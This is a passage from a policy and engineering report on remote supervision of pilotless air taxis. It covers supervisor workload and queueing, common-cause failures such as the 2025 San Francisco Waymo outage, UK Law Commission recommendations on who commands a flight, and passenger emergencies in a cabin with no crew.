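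Radio calls alone would allow a higher number. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, treated the supervisor as a shop with one till, where each call to a controller joins the queue. They used call lengths from the 2022 air taxi simulation, which averaged about 14 seconds. In their model,

average wait = average call length × b ÷ (1 − b)

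where b is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With four aircraft, b is 28% and a call waits about 6 seconds. With eight, b is 55% and the wait is 17 seconds. With twelve, b reaches 80% and the wait is 56 seconds, because the supervisor has so little free time in which to clear a backlog.

The model's assumptions are optimistic, because it includes only routine calls and has the supervisor move from one to the next without a pause. In the simulation, pilots with twelve aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale, and mistakes such as using the wrong callsign were common even with four.

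Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which people performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In their model, six to ten aircraft would keep a supervisor within that range. Three would keep the supervisor busy on the radio only about a fifth of the time. They doubt that the range applies exactly to this job, but it suggests that a supervisor with enough aircraft to stay alert on an ordinary day may have too many in an emergency.

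### When two aircraft need help at once

Suppose each aircraft needs a supervisor's help for five minutes in every ten flight hours. Ten hours is 600 minutes, so the chance that a particular aircraft needs help at any moment is 5/600, or 1 in 120.

Now one aircraft asks for help. If the supervisor has three aircraft, the chance that at least one of the other two already needs help is

1 − (119/120)² = 1.7%

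With ten aircraft there are nine others, and the chance is

1 − (119/120)⁹ = 7.3%

A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would generate about 300 requests a day. If each supervisor had three aircraft, about five of those requests would reach a supervisor who was already busy. If each had ten, about 22 would.

This calculation assumes that a problem on one aircraft doesn't make a problem on another more likely. But a *common-cause event*, such as a storm, a link outage or a faulty software update, causes problems on many aircraft at once. If one request in ten came from an event that affected all of a supervisor's aircraft, the chance of a clash would rise to about 11% with three aircraft and 16% with ten. Most clashes would then come from shared events, even with ten aircraft.

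The waits would also be far longer if every aircraft needed help at the same time. If one supervisor spent five minutes on each in turn, the last of three aircraft would wait 10 minutes and the last of ten would wait 45. An EH216-S can fly for only about 20 minutes on a full battery.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of this kind among Waymo's driverless taxis. The cut knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks at the same time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

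Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and that slow replies added to the congestion. The software could handle most of the junctions, but the remaining requests were too many for the staff on duty.

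The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency crews. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Similarly, an air taxi regulator could approve each aircraft and still miss a shortage of staff on the ground. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

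Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. By January it was sending the fleet an update with more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A car can stop in the road while it waits for an answer, although this may block an ambulance. An aircraft that hovers while it waits drains its battery, and it needs a clear place to land. A similar power cut could also disable the mobile network that carries an air taxi's control link. The supervisor would then lose contact with the aircraft, rather than face a queue of requests, and could not help any of them.

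### The hardest cases and the least practice

Even a supervisor with only one problem to solve may be badly prepared for it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the hardest work. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, including situations the designers could not foresee. The operator also has to watch the machine for hours while it does everything else.

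Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at watching for rare events and lose skills they seldom use. When the automation fails, the operator has to step in without recent practice or a clear idea of how the problem developed. Simulator training helps, but instructors can rehearse only the faults they have thought of. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

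Wisk's description of its supervisor fits this closely. The aircraft handles the frequent and urgent tasks, which frees the supervisor for "the more complex, low-frequency tasks". The supervisor doesn't fly the aircraft and so has no manual flying skill to lose, which answers part of Bainbridge's objection. The supervisor's judgement could still deteriorate. Wisk wants to open the job to people who could not become pilots, for instance because of medical rules, and it has not settled whether supervisors need the training of a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both. Someone who had never flown would have less experience to use in situations the software's rules didn't cover.

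There is some evidence that automation can reduce operators' awareness. Monk and colleagues cite earlier drone experiments in which operators with more automation knew less about what was happening and performed worse, especially when the automation was unreliable.

Supervisors who oversee more aircraft get more practice at handling emergencies. Suppose a serious emergency occurs once in 10,000 flight hours and a supervisor spends 1,500 hours a year on duty. The supervisor would face an emergency about once every seven years with one aircraft, about once every two years with three, and about three times every two years with ten. Even with ten aircraft, emergencies would be too rare to replace simulator training, and the supervisor would have less attention to spare for each one than with fewer aircraft.

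### Handing over the healthy aircraft

One remedy is for the supervisor to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand the others to colleagues. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked 13 experts, including airline pilots, remote pilots and air traffic controllers, about this situation. The pilots preferred to hand over the healthy aircraft because a colleague can understand a normal flight much faster than one that is going wrong.

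The experts made an exception for busy airspace. If the healthy aircraft is approaching a major airport and the troubled one is cruising in a quiet area, it may be safer to hand over the troubled one. They also wanted supervisors for the same area to sit together, so that colleagues would already know the local weather and traffic. Software could then suggest a supervisor who could take on another aircraft, and that person could review the flight before accepting it.

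This is considered opinion, and the study did not measure whether handovers went well. In the Nogales crash, a hurried switch between consoles shut off the engine's fuel, which is a reason to test handovers thoroughly. Handing over a healthy aircraft is at least less hazardous than handing over a faulty one, because the colleague has no fault to diagnose.

Supervisors' spare capacity runs out quickly. If five supervisors have three aircraft each and one aircraft has an emergency, its supervisor can hand the other two to colleagues, who then have four each. That is about the most the Langley researchers thought manageable. If a storm affects all 15 aircraft, no supervisor has the capacity to take on a colleague's aircraft.

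Assigning each supervisor the aircraft in one area makes this worse, because one storm can affect all of them. An operator could give each supervisor aircraft in different places, but the supervisor would then have to track weather and traffic in several areas. Wolter and Davikoff note that this extra work could reduce how many aircraft one person can handle.

### Specialist emergency staff

An operator could instead keep a few people on standby to take over any aircraft in trouble. The experts showed little support for this idea, because paying people to wait reduces the savings that make shared supervision attractive.

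That objection may be premature. In the earlier example, thirty aircraft would need ten supervisors, each overseeing three, and the assigned supervisor would be busy for 1.7% of requests. If three specialists covered all thirty aircraft, all three would be busy for only about 0.2% of requests, since any free specialist could respond. The remaining staff could then oversee more aircraft in normal flight. Specialists would also handle many more emergencies than ordinary supervisors, which would help with the lack of practice Bainbridge described.

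But a specialist must first find out what has happened, so when there is only a minute or two to land, the supervisor who was already watching is more likely to be useful. The calculation also assumes that problems occur independently. Waymo had a dedicated team to answer requests from its cars, but the power cut still overwhelmed the team.

The experts raised a compromise in which the supervisor keeps the aircraft but shares some of the tasks. A colleague could, for example, take the radio calls while the supervisor deals with the fault. Wolter and Davikoff did not explore this in depth, but it would remove the work that fills the queue in Saephan and Sadler's model.

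### Limits on numbers

The evidence supports starting with no more than three or four aircraft per person. It comes mainly from what operators said they could manage, plus one experiment in which a second simultaneous conflict went unattended for about 30 seconds. A regulator should want better data before letting one person supervise even three aircraft carrying passengers.

A fixed limit on aircraft per supervisor is easy to enforce, but it ignores how much attention each aircraft needs. Three aircraft cruising in clear weather may need less attention than one approaching a busy airport in strong wind. Saephan and Sadler note that NASA's working group on the subject suggests workload depends more on how often aircraft need human intervention than on how many there are. An operator could therefore lower the limit when the forecast worsens and delay departures until it has enough staff.

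The same group is developing simulations that an operator could run thousands of times to see when interventions lead to danger, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*. For air taxis, the runs should include storms and network failures that affect the whole fleet, because drawing each fault separately would treat faults as independent, the same mistake as in the 1.7% calculation.

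### Automatic landing

When every supervisor is busy, the aircraft must be able to land without help. Wisk already intends its aircraft to do this after a critical fault. Garmin Autoland's single emergency landing in Colorado is weak evidence that this will work.

When a whole fleet has to land, the aircraft can get in each other's way. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars blocked others, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, suggested that such a jam is difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Air taxis could get into a similar jam if several ranked the same pad as the best place to land. The first would occupy it, and the rest would have less battery left to reach another.

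Aircraft could avoid this by sharing their landing plans, but the network they use might have failed too. It is safer to reserve a different emergency pad for each aircraft on every stretch of its route before takeoff. The number of free pads would then limit how many aircraft could fly at once, regardless of how many supervisors were on duty.

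## Who has the legal authority to decide in an emergency?

Suppose a remote supervisor sees smoke drifting across a landing pad and orders the approaching air taxi to divert to another pad. The flight there would take three minutes, and the battery has four minutes left. The operator's rules require a two-minute reserve on landing, so the software rejects the order and continues to the original pad.

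A pilot on board who disagreed with the autopilot could switch it off and fly to the other pad. Aviation law would allow this, because it gives one person final authority over each flight. Lawmakers are still working out who has that authority when nobody in the cabin can fly.

### The pilot in command

Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, sets out the rules of the air, such as rights of way and signals. The operator designates one pilot to be in command, and that pilot must make sure the aircraft follows the rules. But the pilot may depart from them "in circumstances that render such departure absolutely necessary in the interests of safety".

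The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper on pilotless aircraft, traces this power through UK law, where it appears in three forms:

- Under the rules of the air, the departure must be "absolutely necessary" for safety.
- Under the Air Navigation Order, which makes breaking those rules an offence, a departure is lawful if the pilot needs it to avoid immediate danger.
- Under the Basic Regulation, which sets general safety requirements, a pilot in an emergency "must take any action he/she considers necessary in the interest of safety".

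The last of these is a duty as well as a power, and it depends on what the pilot believes at the time. A pilot who breaks a local rule in an emergency must report it to the authorities without delay.

A pilot in trouble may fly through prohibited airspace or below the minimum height. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure, official guidance is for pilots to stay on their assigned route as they descend. If that would endanger the aircraft, they may go wherever they think best. Other pilots must give way to an aircraft they know is having trouble manoeuvring. Air traffic controllers give instructions, but the pilot in command remains responsible for avoiding a collision.

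This discretion covers poor decisions as well as good ones. The Law Commission contrasts the Hudson River landing with an accident in Derbyshire in 2010, when a light aircraft's engine failed and its pilot also came down in a river. Accident investigators thought a field just beyond the river would have been safer.

### May software break the rules?

"Absolutely necessary" is hard to turn into code. Suppose an air taxi losing power has a 97% chance of reaching the pad on its route and a 99% chance of reaching a field in closed airspace. A pilot would make a judgement on the spot, but an engineer has to decide in advance how large an improvement justifies entering closed airspace. If the threshold is one percentage point, the aircraft goes to the field, and if it is five, it continues to the pad. The engineer also has to allow for the danger the closure was meant to prevent, such as a collision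 with a police helicopter.

In its 2024 paper, the Law Commission consulted the public and the industry on two approaches. Highly automated aircraft could operate outside the rules of the air in an emergency, as pilots can. Alternatively, regulators could write a comprehensive set of emergency rules for these aircraft to follow.

The argument for letting an aircraft break the rules is that nobody can foresee every emergency, and an aircraft with more options may do better overall even if it sometimes chooses badly. The Commission accepted that it may also do worse. An aircraft that breaks the rules may endanger people who relied on it to follow them, and controllers already complain that they cannot predict what automated aircraft will do.

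A comprehensive rulebook would make the aircraft more predictable, and regulators could test whether the software followed it. But the Commission noted that some people expect such a rulebook to be extraordinarily difficult to produce. Whoever wrote it would have to anticipate every situation and exception, and write down value judgements that pilots now make case by case. Policymakers and developers would also have to work together more closely than they ever have.

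The Commission had faced the same problem with driverless cars. It and its Scottish counterpart had asked whether a car should be able to mount the pavement, which is illegal, to avoid an accident. Only 52% of respondents agreed. Supporters wanted the car to have every option a human driver has, while opponents worried about people outside the car. The two commissions concluded that hard rules would not work well here and recommended a forum to discuss how road rules should apply to automated driving.

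For today's air taxis, both approaches would have people decide long before the flight when the aircraft may break the rules of the air. Wisk's software follows fixed rules, so giving it "freedom" would leave that decision to Wisk's engineers, whereas a comprehensive rulebook would leave it to a regulator. The first approach would give real discretion only to machine-learned software, which regulators do not yet have a settled way to certify.

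A regulator could have the manufacturer propose a list of permitted departures from the rules, such as entering closed airspace or landing away from a pad, with the conditions for each. The regulator would approve the list and publish it so that controllers knew what to expect. After each departure from the rules, the operator would have to file a report, as a pilot does now.

### Rewriting the rules of the air

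Many of the rules for ordinary flight also assume that a pilot is on board. For instance, a military aircraft intercepting another rocks its wings and flashes its lights irregularly to mean "follow me", and the other pilot answers by doing the same and following. A pilotless air taxi would need a camera and software that recognised the signal, or a remote supervisor who saw it in time.

The Law Commission considered three ways to adapt the rules, one of which was to amend the existing ones. This would keep a single set of rules for all aircraft. But the rules are spread over many pieces of legislation, and the amended versions might become unwieldy. Changes made now could also turn out to be premature.

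A second way is to let the regulator decide which rules apply to each operation. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) already does this for medium-risk drone flights. This approach is flexible but takes a lot of work for both the regulator and the applicant. Pilots of other aircraft also need to know how a pilotless one will behave, which is harder if each operator has its own conditions.

The third way is to write new rules just for pilotless aircraft. NASA has proposed "digital flight rules", under which aircraft would exchange their positions and planned routes electronically and keep themselves apart. These rules would reduce the need for radio calls, but they would take years to develop, and aircraft using them would still have to share the sky with others that follow the old rules.

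In the UK, pilotless aircraft that carry passengers are subject only to the "applicable" rules of the air. In 2024 there was no guidance on which rules those were, so it was unclear whether even the power to depart from the rules applied to these aircraft.

The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), which summarises the Commission's final report of 20 May, accepts the second approach for now. It expects regulators to learn from early flights and does not expect autonomous flights in the medium term. The Commission recommends a forum where regulators, companies and other airspace users would discuss how the rules should change, as it did for cars. Some consultation respondents wanted emergency procedures for automated systems to be among the first changes. The forum could advise the government but could not change the law, so the 2024 question about emergencies still has no answer.

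### The international standards

Two sets of international standards for remotely piloted aircraft apply from 26 November 2026. One of them, Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, covers operations. ICAO published it in July 2024. The Law Commission describes Part IV's requirements as high-level. They include emergency response procedures, communications, avoiding other aircraft, certifying and training operators, and setting up and ending the control link.

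The other is Amendment 108 to Annex 8, which covers airworthiness and certification. The Commission understands that the UK intends to adopt the amendment's provisions on remotely piloted aircraft. These would allow a single type certificate for a new aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board, and prepare for ground control units to be certified separately.

Both sets of rules are for aircraft with a remote pilot, so they do not cover what should happen when nobody can intervene. They may also be of little use for passenger flights. In 2024 the Law Commission noted that the international framework for remotely piloted aircraft did not explicitly cover carrying passengers. In 2026 it expected the UK to adopt Part IV of Annex 6, but recommended separate national requirements for passenger flights.

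Under Article 12 of the Chicago Convention, each state adopts its own rules of the air but must keep them as close as possible to the international ones, which are in Annex 2. The UK has to give notice if its rules depart from that annex. Over the high seas, the international rules apply directly. An air taxi crossing a city stays within one country, so national law will settle most questions about who is in command.

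### Anyone who can intervene is a pilot

The Law Commission recommends keeping the UK's present definition of a remote pilot. That definition includes someone who only monitors an automatic flight while "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time". The person does not need a control stick. In 2024 the Commission pointed out that the definition does not require the monitoring to be continuous.

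Wisk's supervisors would therefore be remote pilots in UK law. In a 2023 plan for city air taxis, however, Wisk and its owner Boeing wrote that supervisors "will not function as a remote pilot", because software would do the piloting. But the same plan gave supervisors "the ability and command authority to override vehicle actions", which is the kind of power that makes someone a remote pilot under the British definition.

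On a commercial passenger flight, the remote pilot would also have the duties of the *commander*, the British term for the pilot in command of such a flight. A commander is responsible for the safety of the aircraft and everyone on board. Before take-off, the remote pilot would have to ensure that the aircraft was airworthy, properly loaded and able to stay within its operating limits throughout the flight. Ground crew or sensors could do the checks, but the remote pilot would still be legally responsible for them and could refuse to begin the flight.

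The remote pilot would also need a licence, based as far as appropriate on the licences for pilots on board similar aircraft. Wisk hopes to recruit supervisors who could not become pilots, and whether they could be licensed depends on how the CAA interprets "as far as appropriate". The CAA could reasonably drop the manual flying test for supervisors who have no manual controls, but it would have less reason to drop the tests on weather and emergencies.

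A broad definition prevents a company from avoiding a pilot's duties by renaming the job. It also lets controllers and investigators know who was in charge. The Commission acknowledged in 2024 that calling someone who rarely touches the controls a pilot might mislead the public, but it thought clarity and consistency with existing law mattered more.

A more serious problem is that the supervisor could have a duty they cannot carry out. A commander must take whatever action seems necessary for safety, but after a sudden motor failure at 100 metres, the emergency could be over before a Wisk supervisor's order arrived. The law could limit the supervisor's duty to what the controls and the available time allow, and make the operator responsible for the rest.

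### Command of several aircraft

The UK does not specifically ban one person from piloting several passenger aircraft from the ground. The Law Commission recommends that if the regulator authorises this, the law should make clear that one remote pilot can serve as the pilot of all of them.

The Law Commission decided against a fixed limit on the number. More respondents to its consultation wanted an upper limit than didn't want one, but most of those who wanted a limit didn't ask for a specific number. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes the full report's warning that a fixed limit "would risk being arbitrary". The Commission wants the CAA to set the limit for each operation and publish guidance once it has more experience.

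In 2024 the Commission suggested safeguards, including a special licence rating for supervising several passenger aircraft and a limit in each aircraft's flight manual. It also raised the idea of staggering flights so that a supervisor's aircraft do not all take off or land together. Pilots find takeoff and landing the hardest parts of a flight, and air taxis spend a larger share of their time on them than other aircraft do.

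A supervisor responsible for three aircraft would owe a commander's duty to the people on each. If two aircraft had emergencies at once, a duty to do whatever is necessary for each would not determine which to help first. The operator could settle this in advance, for instance by telling supervisors to deal first with the aircraft that has the least time left. Otherwise the supervisor would have to choose between two groups of passengers without guidance.

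Handing an aircraft to a colleague helps only if both people know when command has passed. The Commission considers it important for operators to have a handover process. In the safest process, the colleague would explicitly accept command and the system would record the time. Until then, the first supervisor would remain the commander, even while dealing with another emergency.

Operators would have to establish procedures for any "reasonably foreseeable" emergency. According to Unmanned Airspace, the Commission declined to extend this requirement to emergencies that nobody could foresee. That makes sense, since a company cannot write a procedure for something it has not thought of, but it leaves unforeseen emergencies to the judgement of a supervisor who may have only a few commands to choose from.

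### Switching to autonomous flight

A flight might begin with a supervisor who can intervene, then switch to flying without one. Current UK drone law does not address such switches. The Law Commission found too little information to recommend allowing them in general. If the government does allow them, the Commission wants the law to specify the conditions for a switch and who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

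The government's bill on driverless cars already covered planned handovers of control. The Law Commission explained that a car must issue a "transition demand" before handing control back to the person inside. It thought an aircraft should also give its remote pilot timely warning, and should keep flying safely if the pilot did not respond.

When its control link breaks, a remotely piloted aircraft switches to autonomous flight without warning. The Commission recognised in 2024 that this possibility makes it difficult to distinguish remotely piloted flight from autonomous flight. A rule that treated every brief dropout as a change of command would be impractical.

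One workable division of responsibility, for a link that fails for two minutes, would be:

| Time | Event | Who is responsible for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12:00:00 | The link is working | Remote pilot |
| 12:00:00 | The last valid message arrives | Operator, if the link does not return within ten seconds |
| 12:00:10 | The lost-link procedure begins | Operator |
| 12:02:00 | The link returns | Operator |
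| 12:02:15 | The remote pilot has checked the situation and accepts command | Remote pilot |

The remote pilot would still be accountable for earlier decisions, such as sending the aircraft into an area with poor coverage. The 15 seconds after the link returns give the remote pilot time to understand the situation before becoming responsible for it. An urgent order might have to wait during that time, so the system could let the remote pilot accept command immediately by sending one.

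### When nobody can intervene

If a flight has no remote pilot from the start, someone else must take on the pilot's duties. The Law Commission considered giving them to the operator, to any cabin or ground crew, or to a flight supervisor who could not alter the flight. It preferred the operator, which would be legally responsible for the overall safety of the flight and could delegate practical tasks to staff or technology. It did not formally recommend this for passenger aircraft because it is uncertain how such flights will work.

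The Commission did make a recommendation for medium-risk drone flights. At present, the operator of an autonomous drone must allocate the pilot's duties, such as avoiding collisions. The Commission thought it would be difficult to allocate them to a particular person when nobody can intervene. It recommended instead requiring the operator to use a drone that can perform these duties by itself. For example, the drone would need to avoid crewed aircraft and discontinue the flight if continuing might endanger people.

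If lawmakers applied the same approach to air taxis, the operator would be responsible for what happened in an emergency, but nobody would have the power to change it, because the people who wrote and approved the software would already have made the decisions. When approving the design, the regulator would therefore have to settle many of the questions that the law now leaves to a pilot's judgement.

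The company D-RisQ supports keeping the decision on board in its response to a consultation on traffic management, which the Law Commission published in *Aviation autonomy* (2026). It argues that a captain is responsible for an aircraft's safety today, so an autonomous aircraft must also have the on-board ability to keep itself safe. Ground systems will lose power sooner or later, and the company warns that splitting safety between the air and the ground would make fault hard to establish after an accident. This is a good argument against relying on the ground in an emergency, but a weaker one against letting someone on the ground help while the connection works.

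Orders from the ground could also conflict, because automated traffic services for pilotless aircraft may one day operate alongside human controllers. The Law Commission thinks controlled airspace needs a single controlling authority, but has left open how the automated services and human controllers should coordinate.

### Why there is no flight supervisor yet

Some companies and other interested parties wanted a new legal role for people who oversee several automated aircraft. The Law Commission declined to create one, for four reasons:

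- It would be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot.
- The existing term fits current drone law and the Chicago Convention.
- The role of remote pilot is already sufficient.
- There is too little experience to define a new role that would suit every kind of flight.

These reasons don't apply to a supervisor who cannot intervene, because that person clearly isn't a pilot. In 2024 the Commission saw some value in having such a supervisor, since controllers would know whom to call and one named person would be responsible for tasks such as checking that passengers had fastened their seat belts. But it thought it would be wrong to make someone legally responsible for the safe operation of an aircraft they could not control. It was also unclear how the role would fit the Convention, which assumes that there is a pilot.

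The operator could still employ flight supervisors without a new law. A controller dealing with an emergency needs to speak to a person who knows the aircraft's plan, even if that person cannot change it. A regulator could require the operator to have such a person available during every flight, while leaving the operator legally responsible.

The government must give an interim response to the final report by 20 November 2026, six months after publication, and a full response within a year of publication. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* project page listed no response in July. The recommendations have no legal force until Parliament or ministers act.

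### Who wins when the software refuses?

Under the Law Commission's recommendations, the supervisor who ordered the air taxi away from the smoke would be its commander. A commander may depart from rules, including the two-minute battery reserve, when safety requires it. The supervisor might reasonably think it safer to land with one minute of battery left than to descend through smoke. If the software always enforces the reserve, the commander cannot use this legal power.

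Because the software rejected the command, the supervisor also may not legally be a remote pilot. The definition requires a remote pilot to be able to change the aircraft's course "at any time", and this supervisor could not. Taken literally, it would make the flight autonomous and shift responsibility to the operator. A manufacturer could then ensure that its aircraft legally had no remote pilot by designing the software to reject a wide range of commands.

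A more sensible test of who is in command is what kind of order the software can refuse. The stall protection on an Airbus A320 limits what the captain can do, but the captain is still in command. Similarly, a supervisor could remain the pilot of an air taxi that rejected impossible orders, such as flying for five minutes with four minutes of battery left. But if the software could reject an order merely because it ranked the landing sites differently, the supervisor would have much less authority than a captain.

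In the smoky pad example, the software could warn the supervisor that the diversion would break the reserve rule, then carry out the order if the supervisor confirmed it. This would take a few seconds and would sometimes let a supervisor make a bad decision. Whether the software obeys should also depend on how accurate the battery estimate is. If the estimate could be wrong by more than a minute, the aircraft might not reach the other pad, and there would be good reason for the software to refuse.

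In the United States, the FAA's 2023 plan for city air taxis also has a remote pilot in command, even when the industry is mature, according to the Law Commission. But the pilot watches passively while the automation prompts them on whether to act and what to do. A pilot who notices the smoke before the automation does would have to act without a prompt. A person can hardly have final authority if the software controls when they are consulted. The plan describes future operations, however, and is not a binding rule.

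China's certification conditions for the EH216-S do not specify whose decision prevails if the remote crew and the onboard software disagree. The two crew members might also disagree with each other about the smoke, so one of them has to be in command. Under the Convention's definition, the operator would choose who commands.

The UK copied its definition of a remote pilot from European Union law when it left the EU, so the doubt about the words "at any time" began in EU law. In early 2024, EASA's proposed changes for air taxis covered only those with a pilot on board, and the agency planned to address pilotless passenger aircraft later. If regulators ask companies who remains responsible for a decision, as the agency's 2026 concept paper suggests, an applicant could list every order its software may refuse, the reason for each refusal, and whether the supervisor can insist.

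## What can passengers do in a cabin with no crew?

A remote supervisor may have a captain's legal authority but can't pick up a fire extinguisher or pull one passenger off another. Only the passengers can do that, and an EH216-S carries at most two, sometimes only one. A writer for the investment firm Fidelity International, for example, took a test flight in an EH216 alone.

A pilotless air taxi is better compared with a piloted one than with an airliner. The piloted one wouldn't have cabin crew either, because European rules generally require them only on aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats. Its pilot would be busy flying, but passengers in a pilotless air taxi would still lose a trained person within reach who could turn round to look, give orders and help with the door after landing.

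### Screens, cameras and a voice link

The EH216-S has two 9.7-inch tablets on its dashboard, which give passengers travel information, navigation and media. EHang says that having two screens provides a backup, and that passengers and ground staff have live video and audio contact.

According to ICAO's copy of the Chinese certification conditions, calls on the cabin's voice link must connect automatically, so passengers don't have to wait for someone to pick up, although someone still has to be listening. The aircraft must also give passengers warnings and safety instructions through sound, pictures or signs.

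Wisk plans to have "hospitality managers" on its ground team, but its article on the supervisor's job does not explain how a passenger would reach them or the supervisor.

The Law Commission recommends that operators ensure passengers can contact a crew member at all times. This need not be the remote pilot. A colleague could keep talking to the passengers while the remote pilot arranged a diversion, which would help most when the pilot was also watching other aircraft.

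No operator can guarantee contact "at all times" over a radio link that sometimes fails. If the voice link fails too, passengers will hear only messages stored on the aircraft, so it needs one telling them that the aircraft can land by itself and that they should keep their seat belts on.

### A passenger collapses

On an airliner, cabin crew would lay a passenger in cardiac arrest on the floor, start chest compressions, fetch a defibrillator and ask whether there was a doctor on board. A two-seat cabin has hardly any floor to lay someone on. A companion could still keep someone's airway open, press on a wound or find an inhaler. Someone on the ground could give instructions, as ambulance call handlers do by telephone, and could also watch through a camera.

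A passenger who collapses alone cannot call for help. The supervisor might not notice, since the drone pilots in Monk and colleagues' experiment often neglected things that had no alarm. The aircraft could ask passengers to touch the screen from time to time, and alert the ground if nobody did.

After that, people on the ground can help most by choosing the right landing place. In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for each minute without chest compressions or a defibrillator. Suppose an EH216-S could land in a field in one minute, but an ambulance would take eight minutes to get there. If it instead flew six kilometres to a pad beside a hospital, which would take four minutes at its top permitted speed, paramedics could be waiting and the passenger would get help four minutes sooner.

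The onboard software would not divert, because nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The supervisor can call the ambulance service, compare the times and send a new destination. A delay of ten or twenty seconds matters much less here than after a motor failure.

A companion who had unbuckled to help would have to return to their seat and buckle up before landing. The Law Commission would make the remote pilot responsible for ensuring that passengers wear seat belts during take-off and landing, and whenever else safety requires it. The remote pilot might have to tell someone to leave a dying relative and sit down, because an unbelted adult could injure both of them in a hard landing.

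### Smoke fills the cabin

Airline crews look for the source of smoke, put out any fire they can reach and move passengers away from it. If a phone is burning, they use an extinguisher and then pour water on the phone to cool its battery. An air taxi passenger can do some of this but cannot move away from the fire.

The Chinese conditions require a cabin extinguisher that passengers can easily find, reach and use. They also require the aircraft to alert the remote crew to fire or smoke, but only "if feasible". The main batteries must be isolated from the cabin. The doors must stay shut in flight unless the manufacturer shows that opening them is harmless, so passengers probably can't open a door to clear smoke.

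EHang's announcement, reproduced in 50SKYSHADES's *EH216-S passenger-carrying UAV type certified by Civil Aviation Administration of China*, lists flame resistance and gas toxicity among the company's certification tests. Such tests can show how materials burn and what gases they give off, but not whether a frightened passenger would find the extinguisher.

Someone on the ground can ask a passenger where the smoke is coming from and whether it smells of plastic. The answers matter because a passenger can deal with a burning phone but not with burning wires behind a panel. But as the smoke thickens, the cabin camera shows less, and the passenger may be coughing too hard to talk. The fire may also cut the voice link.

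If the ground below is clear, it would be better for a smoke alarm to start the landing automatically than for the supervisor to talk to the passengers first. The supervisor could cancel the landing if the camera showed a false alarm, such as someone vaping. An EH216-S descending from its ceiling of 120 metres at an assumed 3 metres a second would land in 40 seconds, and a ten-second conversation would use a quarter of that time.

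### One passenger attacks another

Cabin crew can separate two people, move one to another seat and tie an attacker's hands with the help of other passengers. In a two-seater with no crew, nobody else is aboard to help, so only the victim could restrain the attacker.

The supervisor can order the attacker to stop, mention that the camera is recording, and land where police can meet the aircraft. This may work on someone drunk and angry, but is much less likely to work on someone determined to do harm. The supervisor may also find it hard to tell who started the fight.

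Section 94 of the UK's Civil Aviation Act 1982 lets a pilot take reasonable measures against people on board, including authorising restraint. The Law Commission wants remote pilots to have the same power because otherwise there might be nobody who could authorise passengers to act. The Commission would also give powers to any cabin crew and, in narrower circumstances, to passengers acting alone.

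| Who acts | For what purpose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | To protect the aircraft, people or property; to keep order; to put someone off the aircraft or hand them to immigration authorities | Whenever the measures are reasonable |
| Cabin crew, if there are any | The same | When they cannot practicably reach the remote pilot |
| A passenger acting alone | Only to protect the aircraft, people or property | When the passenger reasonably believes the measures are immediately necessary and cannot practicably get the remote pilot's permission |

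A passenger could therefore hold down someone who was trying to force a door open if there was no time to call, but would need the remote pilot's permission to restrain someone who was only shouting. Requiring permission is sensible because a nervous passenger might mistake strange behaviour for a threat. These limits match those for passengers on aircraft with a pilot on board.

The words "cannot practicably" should cover a lack of time as well as a broken link, so that nobody has to wait for an answer while being strangled. Ordinary English law already lets people use reasonable force to defend themselves or others, so a victim would not depend on the new power alone.

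If a colleague of the supervisor answers the call, they could not authorise restraint under these recommendations. That power belongs to the remote pilot, and the extra powers for crew apply only to crew on board. The operator would need a quick way to bring the supervisor onto the call.

Prevention will probably protect passengers better than these powers. The Law Commission would give the remote pilot a duty not to carry anyone who appears so drunk or drugged that they are likely to endanger the flight. In 2024 it leaned towards giving this duty to the operator, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK Law Commission targets flying taxis in latest legal reform proposal*. The change makes sense because the remote pilot can refuse to start the flight. But a remote pilot several kilometres away cannot smell alcohol and would have to rely on ground staff or a brief look through the camera.

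Operators would also need procedures for disruptive passengers. One rule for a two-seater would be to seat strangers together only if both had agreed to share.

### A hard landing, or a landing on water

Crew would tell passengers how to brace before a hard landing, then look for fire outside, choose a safe exit and get people through it. Passengers in an EH216-S would have to do this themselves. They would also have to know when the propellers on the arms around the cabin had stopped, because the blades could kill someone who climbed out too early.

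The Law Commission recommends making the remote pilot responsible for ensuring that passengers get a safety briefing, although ground staff or a recording could deliver it. A video can show passengers how to open the door, but it doesn't test whether they have understood. Having each passenger operate the door handle before take-off would take longer but be much better practice.

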